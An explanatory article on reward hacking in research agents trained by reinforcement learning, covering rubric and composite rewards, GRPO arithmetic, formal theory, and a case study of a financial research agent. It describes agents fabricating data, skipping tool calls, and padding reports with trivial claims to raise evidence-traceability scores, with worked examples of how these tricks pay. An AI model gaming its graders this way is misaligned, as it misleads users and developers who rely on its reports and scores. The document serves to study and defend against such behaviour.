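# Reward hacking in research agents trained by reinforcement learning: scoring tricks and real research skill

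## How research agents are trained and scored

A research agent is a language model that gathers evidence with tools over many steps and then produces a report, an answer or an experimental result. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one called "Deep Research", and *SurveyWeave* (2026), a paper on agents that write literature surveys, lists these products alongside academic prototypes. Developers train many research agents by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates the quality of the research. If a model can raise it in an easier way, such as by adding citations that support nothing, training will reinforce that behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking, and the reports will look more thorough without being so.

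OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) presents the company's agent as a tool for people in finance, science, policy and engineering that produces a report in five to thirty minutes. Someone with time to check every source would hardly need the report, so users rely heavily on the agent's own checking, and it matters whether training rewarded the agent for really doing it.

### From a request to a report

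AgentScope's *How to Train a Finance Deep Research Agent*, an open-source project's account of building such an agent, opens with a typical request to analyse overcapacity in the solar-panel industry over the past two years and assess its effect on the leading companies' profits. Before writing, a human analyst would form a first guess, decide which indicators and company filings could confirm or refute it, look them up, compare the sources that disagree, and change the guess where the figures contradicted it.

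A research agent works in turns. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The model's input begins with a description of the available tools and the user's question. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and then either a tool call or a final answer. Ordinary software outside the model runs the tool call and appends the result to the input, so every turn starts from the full history. The agent in the paper has a search tool, which returns links with short descriptions, and a reading tool, which fetches a page and returns a brief answer to a stated question about it. The run ends when the model gives a final answer, or after ten turns without one.

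For the solar request, an agent might search for figures on factory capacity and panel installations, open an industry report, and fetch the annual reports of a few manufacturers. It might then find that two sources date the fall in prices differently, and search again to settle that before writing its report. One complete attempt like this during training, including the tool calls and the final report, is called a rollout. The model being trained is called the policy, because it can be treated as a rule for choosing what to do next.

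*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deep search, which is finding a specific fact, from deep research, where the hard part is reconciling many sources in one report. Both require the same minimal tools (search, fetch a page, stop), but they differ greatly in how easy they are to score.

### Why a report has no answer key

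*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) contrasts short-answer tests, which have verifiable answers, with long reports, where the agent has to weigh conflicting evidence and organise it. Two competent analysts could answer the solar request with different companies, periods and measures of profit, and both could be right. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) add that people seldom spell out what they want from a long answer, and that judging one often takes current information that the scoring model does not have in memory.

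The AgentScope team collected good questions without answers. They decided against training the agent to imitate expert-written reports because such reports are expensive and imitation limits the agent to the skill of the people it copies.

Developers train against a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality they want. The score usually comes from comparing the agent's output with a known answer or a later real-world event, or from a second model that applies a list of criteria. Developers also combine these methods. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training on tasks with known answers and on more open-ended tasks with grading criteria, with a reasoning model grading both.

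### Known answers and later events

Even when the correct answer is known, a scoring rule can misjudge the agent's answer. The strictest rule, exact match, accepts only the same string of text, so it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. A common softer rule, the F1 score, measures how many words the answer shares with the key. If the key reads "margins fell in 2024" and the agent writes "margins rose in 2024", three of the four words match and the wrong answer scores 0.75.

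Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with a judge, a language model that decides whether an output meets set criteria, in this case agreement with the known answer. The agent they trained this way did substantially better. The training judge was a cheap model, but it agreed with the stronger model used for evaluation in 97.62% of cases. This is reassuring for short answers that can be checked against a known answer, but much less so for long reports with no known answer.

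When rewards come from later events, no judge has to rate the quality of the agent's work. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives questions at eight each evening about events due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a given two-degree band. It must search the web at least once and then state a probability. The system stores the rollout, looks up the outcome the following evening, computes the reward and updates the model. The answer cannot leak because it does not exist when the agent makes its prediction. However, the method works only for questions that are settled soon and clearly, and a good outcome is weak evidence of good reasoning when chance plays a large part. *Trade-R1* (2026) makes this point about stock-market returns, where a profit may come from luck.

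### Rubrics

The solar report fits neither method, and for work of this kind developers turn to a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard form. A judge checks each criterion separately and records c = 1 if the report meets it and c = 0 if not. With weights w, the reward for k criteria is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

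which is the weighted share of the criteria that the report meets. Matching a known answer is the special case with one criterion. In their experiments, on medical and scientific questions, a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each question and labelled them by importance; an essential criterion weighed 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3.

Here is an invented rubric for the solar request, with those weights and two reports:

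| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares factory capacity with demand, with figures | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Traces the effect on profits in company filings | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Considers other causes of falling profits | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Includes a summary table | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 |

Report A never establishes the effect on profits, which the user asked about, yet it gets the same score as a report that does. This happens because additive scoring lets points gained on one criterion offset points lost on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation. A designer can prevent it with a gate, a condition that must be met before other points count, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default.

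Scoring details vary. The judge in Shao and colleagues' system can also award half a point for a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rubrics that also list undesirable properties and gives credit for avoiding them. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall score, but that score doesn't show how the criteria were traded off against each other.

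Models do seem to learn something from rubrics. Compared with a judge that marked each answer from 1 to 10, the best version in that study brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics to score medical conversations. It also gained 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is more relevant here because a multiple-choice test gives no credit for an answer that merely resembles a good one.

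### From scores to training: GRPO

A reward changes nothing until an algorithm acts on it. The usual choice for research agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for training a mathematics model. For each question it works as follows:

1. The policy produces a group of rollouts for the same question. DeepSeek sampled 64.
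2. The scoring system gives each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. It adjusts the model so that the text of rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more probable and the text of those with a negative advantage less so. A limit on the size of each step, and often a penalty for drifting far from an earlier copy of the model, keep the change small.

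Suppose four solar reports earn rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the worst report less likely and the best more likely, and it neither reinforces nor discourages the middle two.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, stresses that a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of its peers, so the highest-scoring of four poor reports still gets a positive advantage. The division also removes the effect of how far apart the rewards are. Had the four rewards been 0.59, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61, the advantages would have been the same, and a difference of one hundredth, perhaps from an extra heading that raised the judge's score, would have pushed the model as hard as a difference of two tenths. In the basic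 version, with one reward at the end, all the text the model wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a careful reading of a filing and a pointless paragraph in the same winning report are reinforced equally. Over many rollouts, the effect on pointless paragraphs should average out, unless they raise the score.

### A typical composite reward

Developers often add other terms to the rubric. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained a small research agent with GRPO, eight rollouts to a question, on this sum:

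R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation + 0.1 × search

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The rubric term is a weighted mean like the one above, with marks from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The format term checks for a properly marked final answer, visible reasoning, citations in the text and at least one valid tool call. The search term rises with the number of valid tool calls and reaches its maximum at six. For the citation term, a judge checks whether the cited passage supports each claim in the report, and gives no credit for a factual claim that lacks a citation it needs. Part of the citation term depends only on form, including the number of different citations and how evenly they are spread through the text.

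If Report A has perfect format, six tool calls and a citation score of 0.5, its total is 0.33 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.73. The format and search terms supply 0.30 of this. An agent could earn all 0.30 with six valid tool calls, some visible reasoning, an inline citation and a properly marked answer, even if its research was poor. GRPO reduces this problem because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. Once every rollout in a group earns the full 0.30, that amount cancels out, and only the rubric and citation terms separate the reports. These easy points therefore matter most early in training, while some rollouts still miss them.

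Format rewards may not be necessary, since Wan and colleagues found that their agent, which answered short questions, did as well without them. Zhu and colleagues' composite reward did produce a capable agent, whose average score on three outside benchmarks rose from 60.8 to 68.3 during RL. But those benchmarks also score long reports largely by rubric, so the rise alone doesn't rule out that the agent became better at satisfying rubrics in general.

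### Reward hacking, error, ignorance and leakage

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, describes reward hacking as raising a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artifacts, without improving the outcome the designers intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats it as a kind of specification gaming, which is satisfying the literal objective but not its purpose, and reserves the term "reward hacking" for exploits of a reward or a measurement. When a research agent hacks its reward, the proxy reward rises while the quality of the research stalls or falls. A scoring trick is the behaviour that causes this by earning reward without the work the reward was meant to measure.

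Most bad reports come from ordinary errors rather than reward hacking. Yu and colleagues list several: malformed tool calls, dead links, relying on search snippets instead of reading the page, stopping too early, and overlooking contradictions between sources. A genuine error brings no reward, so training should make it rarer. But the same behaviour can be an error or a trick. An agent that reads only snippets may search badly, or it may have learned that reports based on snippets score as well as those based on full pages. A reader can rarely tell which from a single transcript. The habit is a trick if it spreads during training while the reward climbs, then fades once the designers stop rewarding it.

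An agent that invents facts may be ignorant rather than reward hacking. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, to the statistics of a model's initial training on text: where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will make some false ones. A model that does not know a manufacturer's profit margin may therefore supply a likely figure even without a badly designed research reward. But they also argue that hallucination persists because most tests score a lucky guess above an admission of doubt. Under such scoring, ignorance shades into reward hacking. An agent with a working search tool is reward hacking if it stops looking figures up because invented ones earn as much.

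Leakage is a fault in the test that lets a model score well without doing research. If a benchmark's questions and answers enter a model's training data, the model can recall them. Agents that browse can also come across the answers during the test. OpenAI found the answers to GAIA, a public benchmark of practical questions, widely available online and blocked several sites before testing its deep research agent. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only a benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain the answer. New questions or blocked sites can fix leakage, but reward hacking requires a different reward, because the old scoring would still reward the same tricks on new questions.

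### What would count as research skill

Research skill is the ability to find, check and reason from evidence, including in ways the training score does not measure. On the solar request, a skilled agent would open the filings, notice that an industry body and a manufacturer give different capacity figures, explain which it relies on, and abandon its first guess if it found that profits had held up. Its claims would have grounding, meaning that evidence it retrieved supports them. Yu and colleagues ask for grounding, consistency across sources and completeness together, since a report can easily achieve one at the expense of another. For example, a cautious list of sourced facts may never answer the question.

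They also warn that a correct answer can come from invalid reasoning, so the final text alone is not enough evidence. AgentScope similarly distinguishes a report that looks like good research from one produced by valid methods. Skill and tricks both raise the training reward, so the reward can't be used to distinguish them. Better evidence comes from the record of tool calls, unfamiliar questions, and a reference judge. This is a stronger judge or panel of judges that the developers keep out of training and use only to check the score.

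## Theory: why a higher score can come without better research

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the effect in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. The law doesn't specify which measures fail, how badly, or after how much effort. Researchers have tried to answer those questions with formal accounts of reward hacking.

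The field's standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company trained an RL agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. The training algorithm worked correctly, since circling earned more points than racing. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points for steps toward a goal, and notes that such points can change which behaviour scores highest. The search term in Zhu and colleagues' composite reward, which rewards up to six tool calls, is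 also a shaping reward.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward that a policy π earns and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

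A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round, as it does with circling the lagoon and racing normally. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, though it may still give two policies the same score when one is better.

Their main theorem shows that unhackable proxies are rare. If the set of policies contains an open set, then two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same value. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. This is true of the set of all policies and of the set of policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, so considering only high scorers doesn't avoid the result. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the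 current state and action.

This happens because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. The true reward and the proxy are therefore both linear functions of the same frequencies. If they rank policies differently, the proxy rises while the true reward falls in some direction, and a set of policies that includes every slight adjustment includes a step in that direction. A finite list of policies may include no such step, and Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected a detail of the finite-list result, which fails if the policies' frequencies all lie on one line.

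The main theorem may not cover language models. If every possible history of text counts as a state, even a model with billions of parameters can reach only a thin slice of the conceivable policies, which contains no open set. Only some infinite sets of this kind allow unhackable proxies. But even without the theorem, a rubric is hackable by definition if it scores one worse report above a better one and the model can learn to write either. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is more useful to a designer. It says that leaving things out of a reward is safe if everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any single thing included. The invented solar rubric in the previous section badly breaks this rule, because it gives credit for a summary table and none for accurate figures.

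Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is also very strict. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy reward hackable, even if no training run would ever produce policies like them.

### Proxies that track quality only under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a definition which condemns nearly every proxy cannot separate reasonable ones from absurd ones. Their own definition starts from a base policy. Laidlaw, in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the paper, explains this as the behaviour that the designer had in mind, or that produced the data behind the reward. The definition has two parts:

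1. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

A player who races the boat normally hits more targets by getting further round the course, so points and progress correlate. They stop correlating in the lagoon, where normal racing doesn't take the boat. The same thing can happen with reports. In reports by human analysts, many sources and evenly spread citations probably indicate careful work, because few analysts would add them without reading anything. A designer who rewards those features has therefore chosen a sensible proxy for careful work, judging by the reports that exist when training begins.

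Laidlaw and colleagues tested five simulated environments. In each, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestrained optimisation of the proxy drove the true reward below its starting level. In the language-model environment, which used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, that score fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

They also proved a bound on how much damage optimisation can do. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, and let χ² (chi-squared divergence) measure how far the situations and actions of the new policy differ from those of the old. Then

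true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is one standard deviation and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the policy has to move further for the same proxy gain and χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. This is the theoretical reason for penalising a model that drifts from its starting point. In the language-model environment, a χ² penalty raised the true reward slightly above its starting level, to 16.94.

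The threshold in the second part of the definition is lenient. An agent's research might improve for a hundred training steps, then lose half of that improvement while its score keeps rising. This would not count as reward hacking, because the agent would still do better research than the base policy. Someone deciding when to stop training would still want to know about the decline.

### The curve that rises and falls

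Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such a loss develops. Because human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, they used a large "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The experiments used GPT-3 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still builds on this gold-score curve.

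For RL, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The constant α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β reflects how quickly the benefit erodes. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. In their runs d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked at step 200 would be back at its starting quality by about step 540. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and therefore a later and higher peak. The formula fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

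Gao and colleagues also considered why the curve turns down. If a proxy equals the true quality plus well-behaved random noise, selecting for the proxy partly selects for noise, so quality still rises, but by less than the score. Quality falls only if the relation between score and quality changes as the model moves away from familiar outputs. For example, longer answers may be better within the reward model's training data but not beyond it. This is the breakdown of correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Gao and colleagues left out deliberate manipulation of the proxy because they considered their models too weak for it, and they warned that the formula might fail for stronger models.

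The same shape has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a rise and fall with rubric rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons the proxy is based on. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

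An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so optimising the proxy does no harm. Errors matter only when they favour behaviour the model can reach.

### A formatting bonus under GRPO

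How hard training pushes on such an error depends on the algorithm. Suppose four rollouts answer the solar request with equally good research. Three score 0.60, and the fourth scores 0.65 because of its formatting alone. The mean is 0.6125 and the standard deviation about 0.0217, so GRPO gives these advantages:

- formatted report: (0.65 − 0.6125) / 0.0217 ≈ +1.73
- each of the others: (0.60 − 0.6125) / 0.0217 ≈ −0.58

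Had the fourth rollout instead uncovered decisive evidence in a company filing and scored 0.95, the advantages would have been exactly the same. (Some implementations use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

The effect is also stronger when formatting is rare. When k of K rollouts share the higher score, each has an advantage of √((K − k)/k). In a group of four, that is 1.73 for a single formatted report, 1.00 each for two and 0.58 each for three. Once all four are formatted, the bonus cancels out, but the model still formats its reports.

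Real reports seldom tie this neatly. When their scores differ by a tenth or more for other reasons, those differences determine most of the advantage. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found the same arithmetic when training a film recommender, where a film suggested by one person out of 40 could earn the same advantage as one suggested by all of them. They call this a worst case, and in one of their setups training with such fractional rewards worked about as well as the alternative. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the more general point that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. Rubric scores for several decent reports on one question are likely to be noisy and close together.

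Some developers therefore leave out the division. In that paper, doing so improved results with a noisy learned reward and made little difference in mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong. Without the division, the formatted report would have an advantage of 0.0375, and the report with the decisive filing would have 0.2625. Training would still reinforce the formatting trick, but it would reinforce finding the filing seven times as strongly.

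### Whether inventing data pays

Suppose the agent cannot find a manufacturer's profit margin and makes up a plausible one, which raises the analysis score by 0.3. The judge detects the made-up figure with probability q and then deducts a penalty c. The average gain is 0.3 − qc, so making up the figure raises the average score whenever qc is below 0.3.

| Chance of detection (q) | Cost needed to make inventing unprofitable |
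|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 0.6 |
| 0.3 | more than 1.0 |
| 0.1 | more than 3.0 |
| 0.02 | more than 15 |

Setting the whole reward to zero when a judge catches an invention may not be enough to discourage inventing. If an honest report scores 0.6 on a rubric from 0 to 1 and an embellished one scores 0.9, inventing still raises the expected reward as long as the judge catches fewer than a third of cases. If the judge catches only one in ten, it would have to deduct more than 3 points, three times the score of a perfect report, to remove the advantage.

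The rule applies to the choice between inventing a figure and leaving it out. An agent that can find the real margin earns the same 0.3 without the risk, so the incentive to invent is strongest where evidence is scarce or the search would take many tool calls. When effort reduces an agent's net reward, it is rational for the agent to target the criteria that take the least effort to meet.

GRPO makes large penalties less effective than the simple rule implies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that a rollout's advantage has a floor set by the size of the group. Beyond a certain point, a bigger penalty adds almost nothing, while every other rollout in the group, including any invention the judge missed, moves towards the same positive advantage. Suppose a group has three honest reports that score 0.6 and one report with invented data. The invented report's advantage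 is +1.73 if the judge misses the invention and −1.73 if the judge catches it, for any penalty c above 0.3. At a detection rate of q, the average advantage is 1.73 × (1 − 2q), which stays positive until the judge catches half of all inventions. With q = 0.2 and c = 3, inventing data loses 0.3 of reward on average, yet training still pushes the model on average to do it more. The result is less extreme when honest reports vary. If they scored 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the break-even detection rate at the same penalty would be about 0.35, still well above the 0.1 that the simple rule gives.

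### What training will find

These calculations show whether a reward favours a behaviour once it occurs, but not whether it will occur. Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". RL can reinforce only behaviours that appear in a rollout, so Wahi distinguishes the behaviours a model could in principle produce from those an optimiser discovers. For a trick with a fixed starting probability, the chance of discovery depends on the number of rollouts. If one rollout in a thousand contains the trick, a training step with 800 rollouts has a 55% chance of including it at least once. If one in a million does, the chance is 33% over 500 such steps.

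So the model's starting habits matter a great deal. A research agent doesn't need exploration to learn to invent a profit margin, because language models already fill gaps with plausible figures. They also already pad their answers and use confident wording. Tampering with the software that computes the score may be much rarer at the start. A penalty for drifting from the starting model gives little protection against the common habits because, as Wahi points out, a small shift can concentrate probability on an exploit that was already close to the model's starting behavior.

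How often a model cheats at the start of training does not fully determine how soon cheating takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small models solved coding problems with known loopholes, and noted the step at which at least half the rollouts involved cheating. Some models that cheated more at first took longer to reach that step, while others that rarely cheated found the loophole and quickly came to use it more often. For the same starting model, the timing changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem, and it varied between repeats of an identical run. More rollouts per problem made cheating take over sooner, as expected, since each extra rollout is another chance to find the loophole. A better ordering of the same problems almost doubled how long training ran before cheating took over.

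Deng and colleagues could count the cheating because a program detects it in code. For a research agent, the quantities in the theory are harder to obtain. The rate at which a particular judge misses invented figures has to be measured, because theory doesn't determine it. So does the correlation between a rubric and real quality among the reports that a model writes halfway through training. Even locating the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve requires a measure of true quality, and their gold model only imitated human judgement. Measuring the true quality of the solar report would require someone to check it against the filings.

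## A case report: training a financial research agent

The solar request comes from a team that trained a model to answer questions of that kind. To do this, the team had to score the quality of financial reports numerically. AgentScope's *Engineering Blog* published the team's account on 13 April 2026. The team used AgentJet, a training framework from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, and released the code as DeepFinance. The account describes a first reward that failed, the reward that replaced it, and the data tools, whose failures also pushed the model towards cheating.

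### The first reward

The team started with a benchmark. Experienced analysts designed 30 questions, six in each of five areas: the wider economy, industries, news events, individual stocks, and companies. A judge compares the agent's report with an expert reference and assesses what AgentScope calls analytical sufficiency, which means that the report organises evidence and reasons from it instead of stating unsupported conclusions. The team chose comparison because it is more stable than absolute marks.

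Training needed far more questions, so the team generated about 1,000 with the same mix of areas. For each one, they chose a research direction from a list of question types, gathered real data on it with financial tools, wrote a difficult question, and reworded it for variety.

At first the reward was only the benchmark's analytical sufficiency score. Some of the resulting analysis relied on unreliable data, and some reports had the formal structure of an analysis but no depth. The team thinks the score failed to distinguish being thorough from appearing thorough, and concludes that poor rewards teach "scoring tricks, not research skills." The team also warns that optimising this score alone encourages an agent to skip tool calls and fabricate data.

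The released code shows how this could happen. The judge for analytical sufficiency receives the question, the finished report and a reference answer, but not the record of tool calls. It therefore cannot distinguish a profit margin the agent looked up from one it invented, and an invented margin that suits the argument may score higher than a real one that complicates it. Omitting the record does less harm in a benchmark, where the models were never trained on the score and their better-argued reports are probably better researched too.

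The team gives no figures for these failures, such as how many rollouts contained invented data, and doesn't show the first reward climbing while the quality of the research stalled. Unreliable data services may also have caused the failures. Later in the account, the team describes early experiments in which such services led models to avoid tool calls and fabricate data, the same two behaviours it blames on the reward. Both causes could easily have operated at once, because failing tools make honest research harder and a judge without access to the evidence doesn't penalize invented data. Training on the old reward with reliable tools would have separated the two causes, but the team reports no such run.

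### One objective and three constraints

The new reward kept analytical sufficiency as its core objective, with the largest weight, and added three terms that the team calls constraints: factuality, citation traceability and presentation. The team wanted all of them because pursuing any one goal alone causes problems. Rewarding only factual accuracy produces cautious reports that pass on data without explaining it, rewarding only depth produces persuasive but unsupported conclusions, and rewarding only polish discourages exploration.

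ModelScope, the platform that hosts the project's documentation, gives the formula:

reward = sum of (weight × score) + tool-call penalty

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The documentation lists five scores, but the blog lists four. The documentation also gives two different sets of default weights, one beside the formula and one in a table of settings.

| Score | What the judge looks for | Weight beside the formula | Weight in the settings table |
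|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical sufficiency | Depth, coverage and reasoning, against a reference answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Presentation | Layout and ease of reading | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Citation compliance | Key facts have citations, and the citations are genuine | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Evidence traceability | Each claim traces back to data that a tool returned | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Citation-logic audit | The cited source supports the sentence | 0.0 | 0.0 |

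Both sets switch off the citation-logic audit, the check aimed most directly at citations that look right but support nothing. The settings table also switches off evidence traceability. The run described in the blog probably used other weights, since the team lists factuality, under the code name "audit", among the four parts of its final reward. The names and settings were also still changing. *feat*, a code change proposed by TaoShuchang, renamed the description of evidence traceability "Reference Logic Audit", and according to an automated review of the change, the training scripts no longer set an evidence-traceability weight. The released recipe may therefore train on a different reward from the one the blog describes.

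These terms are constraints only in a loose sense, because the formula adds the scores together and no term acts as a gate. With the weights in the settings table, a gain of 0.10 on analysis offsets a fall of 0.20 in the citation score. The redesign also kept the score that had failed as half of the new reward. It reduced the net reward for cheating on that score, by an amount that depends on the details of the other terms.

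### Splitting extraction from scoring

A judge that gives a long report one overall mark will not give the same mark every time. Under GRPO, that noise can affect training as much as real differences in quality do. The team therefore divided the grading between a model and ordinary code.

Suppose a report says that gross margin fell from 18% to 12%, citing the 2024 annual report. The judge records whether the sentence contains explicit data, whether it cites a source, and whether the data fit the conclusion. Fixed rules then turn those answers into scores, so the same answers always produce the same score. When a score looks wrong, the developers can check whether the judge misread the report or the rule was badly written.

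The judge still has discretion under this division. It must decide whether a passage supports a claim, which is the hard part, and if it decides wrongly, the rule will calculate a precise score from the wrong answer. The team handles this problem well for evidence traceability. Before giving a verdict, the judge must identify the step in the rollout where the evidence appeared and quote it in at most 120 characters. Numbers and dates must appear literally in the tool's output. Anyone can then search the record for the quotation, which they could not do with only an overall score.

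The released code does not treat analytical sufficiency this way, however. Qwen-max, an Alibaba model, scores the whole report by comparing it with a reference answer, so the largest part of the reward still depends on one model's overall impression. The code also loads reference answers for the training questions, although the team stresses that training needed only good questions. The documentation rules out human-written answers as supervision, so a model may have written the reference answers. If so, the agent was trained partly to write reports that one model would score well against another model's answers.

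### The evidence-traceability formula

To score evidence traceability, the judge breaks the report into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and separates firm claims from openly speculative ones. It then finds each firm claim supported, contradicted, without evidence, or unclear. With S, C, N and U for the numbers of each, and H for the total number of firm claims, the base score is

base = (S − 1.4C − 0.9N − 0.4U) / H

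If a report makes 20 firm claims, of which 14 are supported, 1 is contradicted, 4 have no evidence and 1 is unclear, its base score is (14 − 1.4 − 3.6 − 0.4) / 20 = 8.6 / 20 = 0.43.

The agent could raise this score in several ways:

| Change to the report | Calculation | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 / 20 | 0.43 |
| Add 20 trivial supported claims | 28.6 / 40 | 0.715 |
| Delete the 4 claims without evidence, or label them as speculation | 12.2 / 16 | 0.76 |
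| Find evidence for those 4 claims | 16.2 / 20 | 0.81 |

The formula is right to give more credit for finding evidence than for deleting unsupported claims, and more for either than for leaving the claims in place. Readers would also want the agent to label a guess as a guess when the evidence doesn't exist, though an agent might do this to avoid looking for evidence.

An agent can raise this score by padding its report. One of its tools returns basic company profiles, so it could fill a solar report with true and traceable claims about stock codes, founding dates and head-office addresses. Twenty such claims raise the score from 0.43 to 0.715 without correcting any of the six bad claims. Forty raise it to 48.6 / 60 = 0.81, the same score the agent would get by finding the missing evidence.

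Rearranging the formula shows why. Since S = H − C − N − U,

base = 1 − (2.4C + 1.9N + 1.4U) / H

The formula divides a fixed penalty for each bad claim by the number of firm claims, so a bad claim lowers the score less in a report that makes more firm claims. A claim without evidence lowers the score by 0.095 in a report with 20 firm claims and by 0.0475 in a report with 40.

The final score multiplies the base by three other factors, which might have prevented this:

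- misattribution factor = 1 − 0.7 × the misattribution rate, with a minimum of zero
- selection factor = claims extracted / claims expected, with a maximum of 1
- coverage factor = 0.65 + 0.35 × the coverage of numbers and dates

None of these factors penalises extra claims. If the misattribution rate is the share of claims that the report credits to the wrong source, padding lowers it. The selection and coverage factors guard against a judge that extracts too few claims and so overlooks the bad ones. Extra claims can only raise the selection factor or leave it unchanged, unless the expected number of claims grows with the length of the report and the judge skips much of the padding. Coverage would fall only if the padding contained numbers that the judge missed.

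Suppose the original report misattributes 2 of its 20 claims, has 80% coverage of its numbers and dates, and has a selection factor of 1. Its final score is 0.43 × 0.93 × 1 × 0.93 = 0.37. Adding 20 trivial claims without numbers raises the score to 0.715 × 0.965 × 1 × 0.93 = 0.64. The misattribution factor slightly increases the gain from padding.

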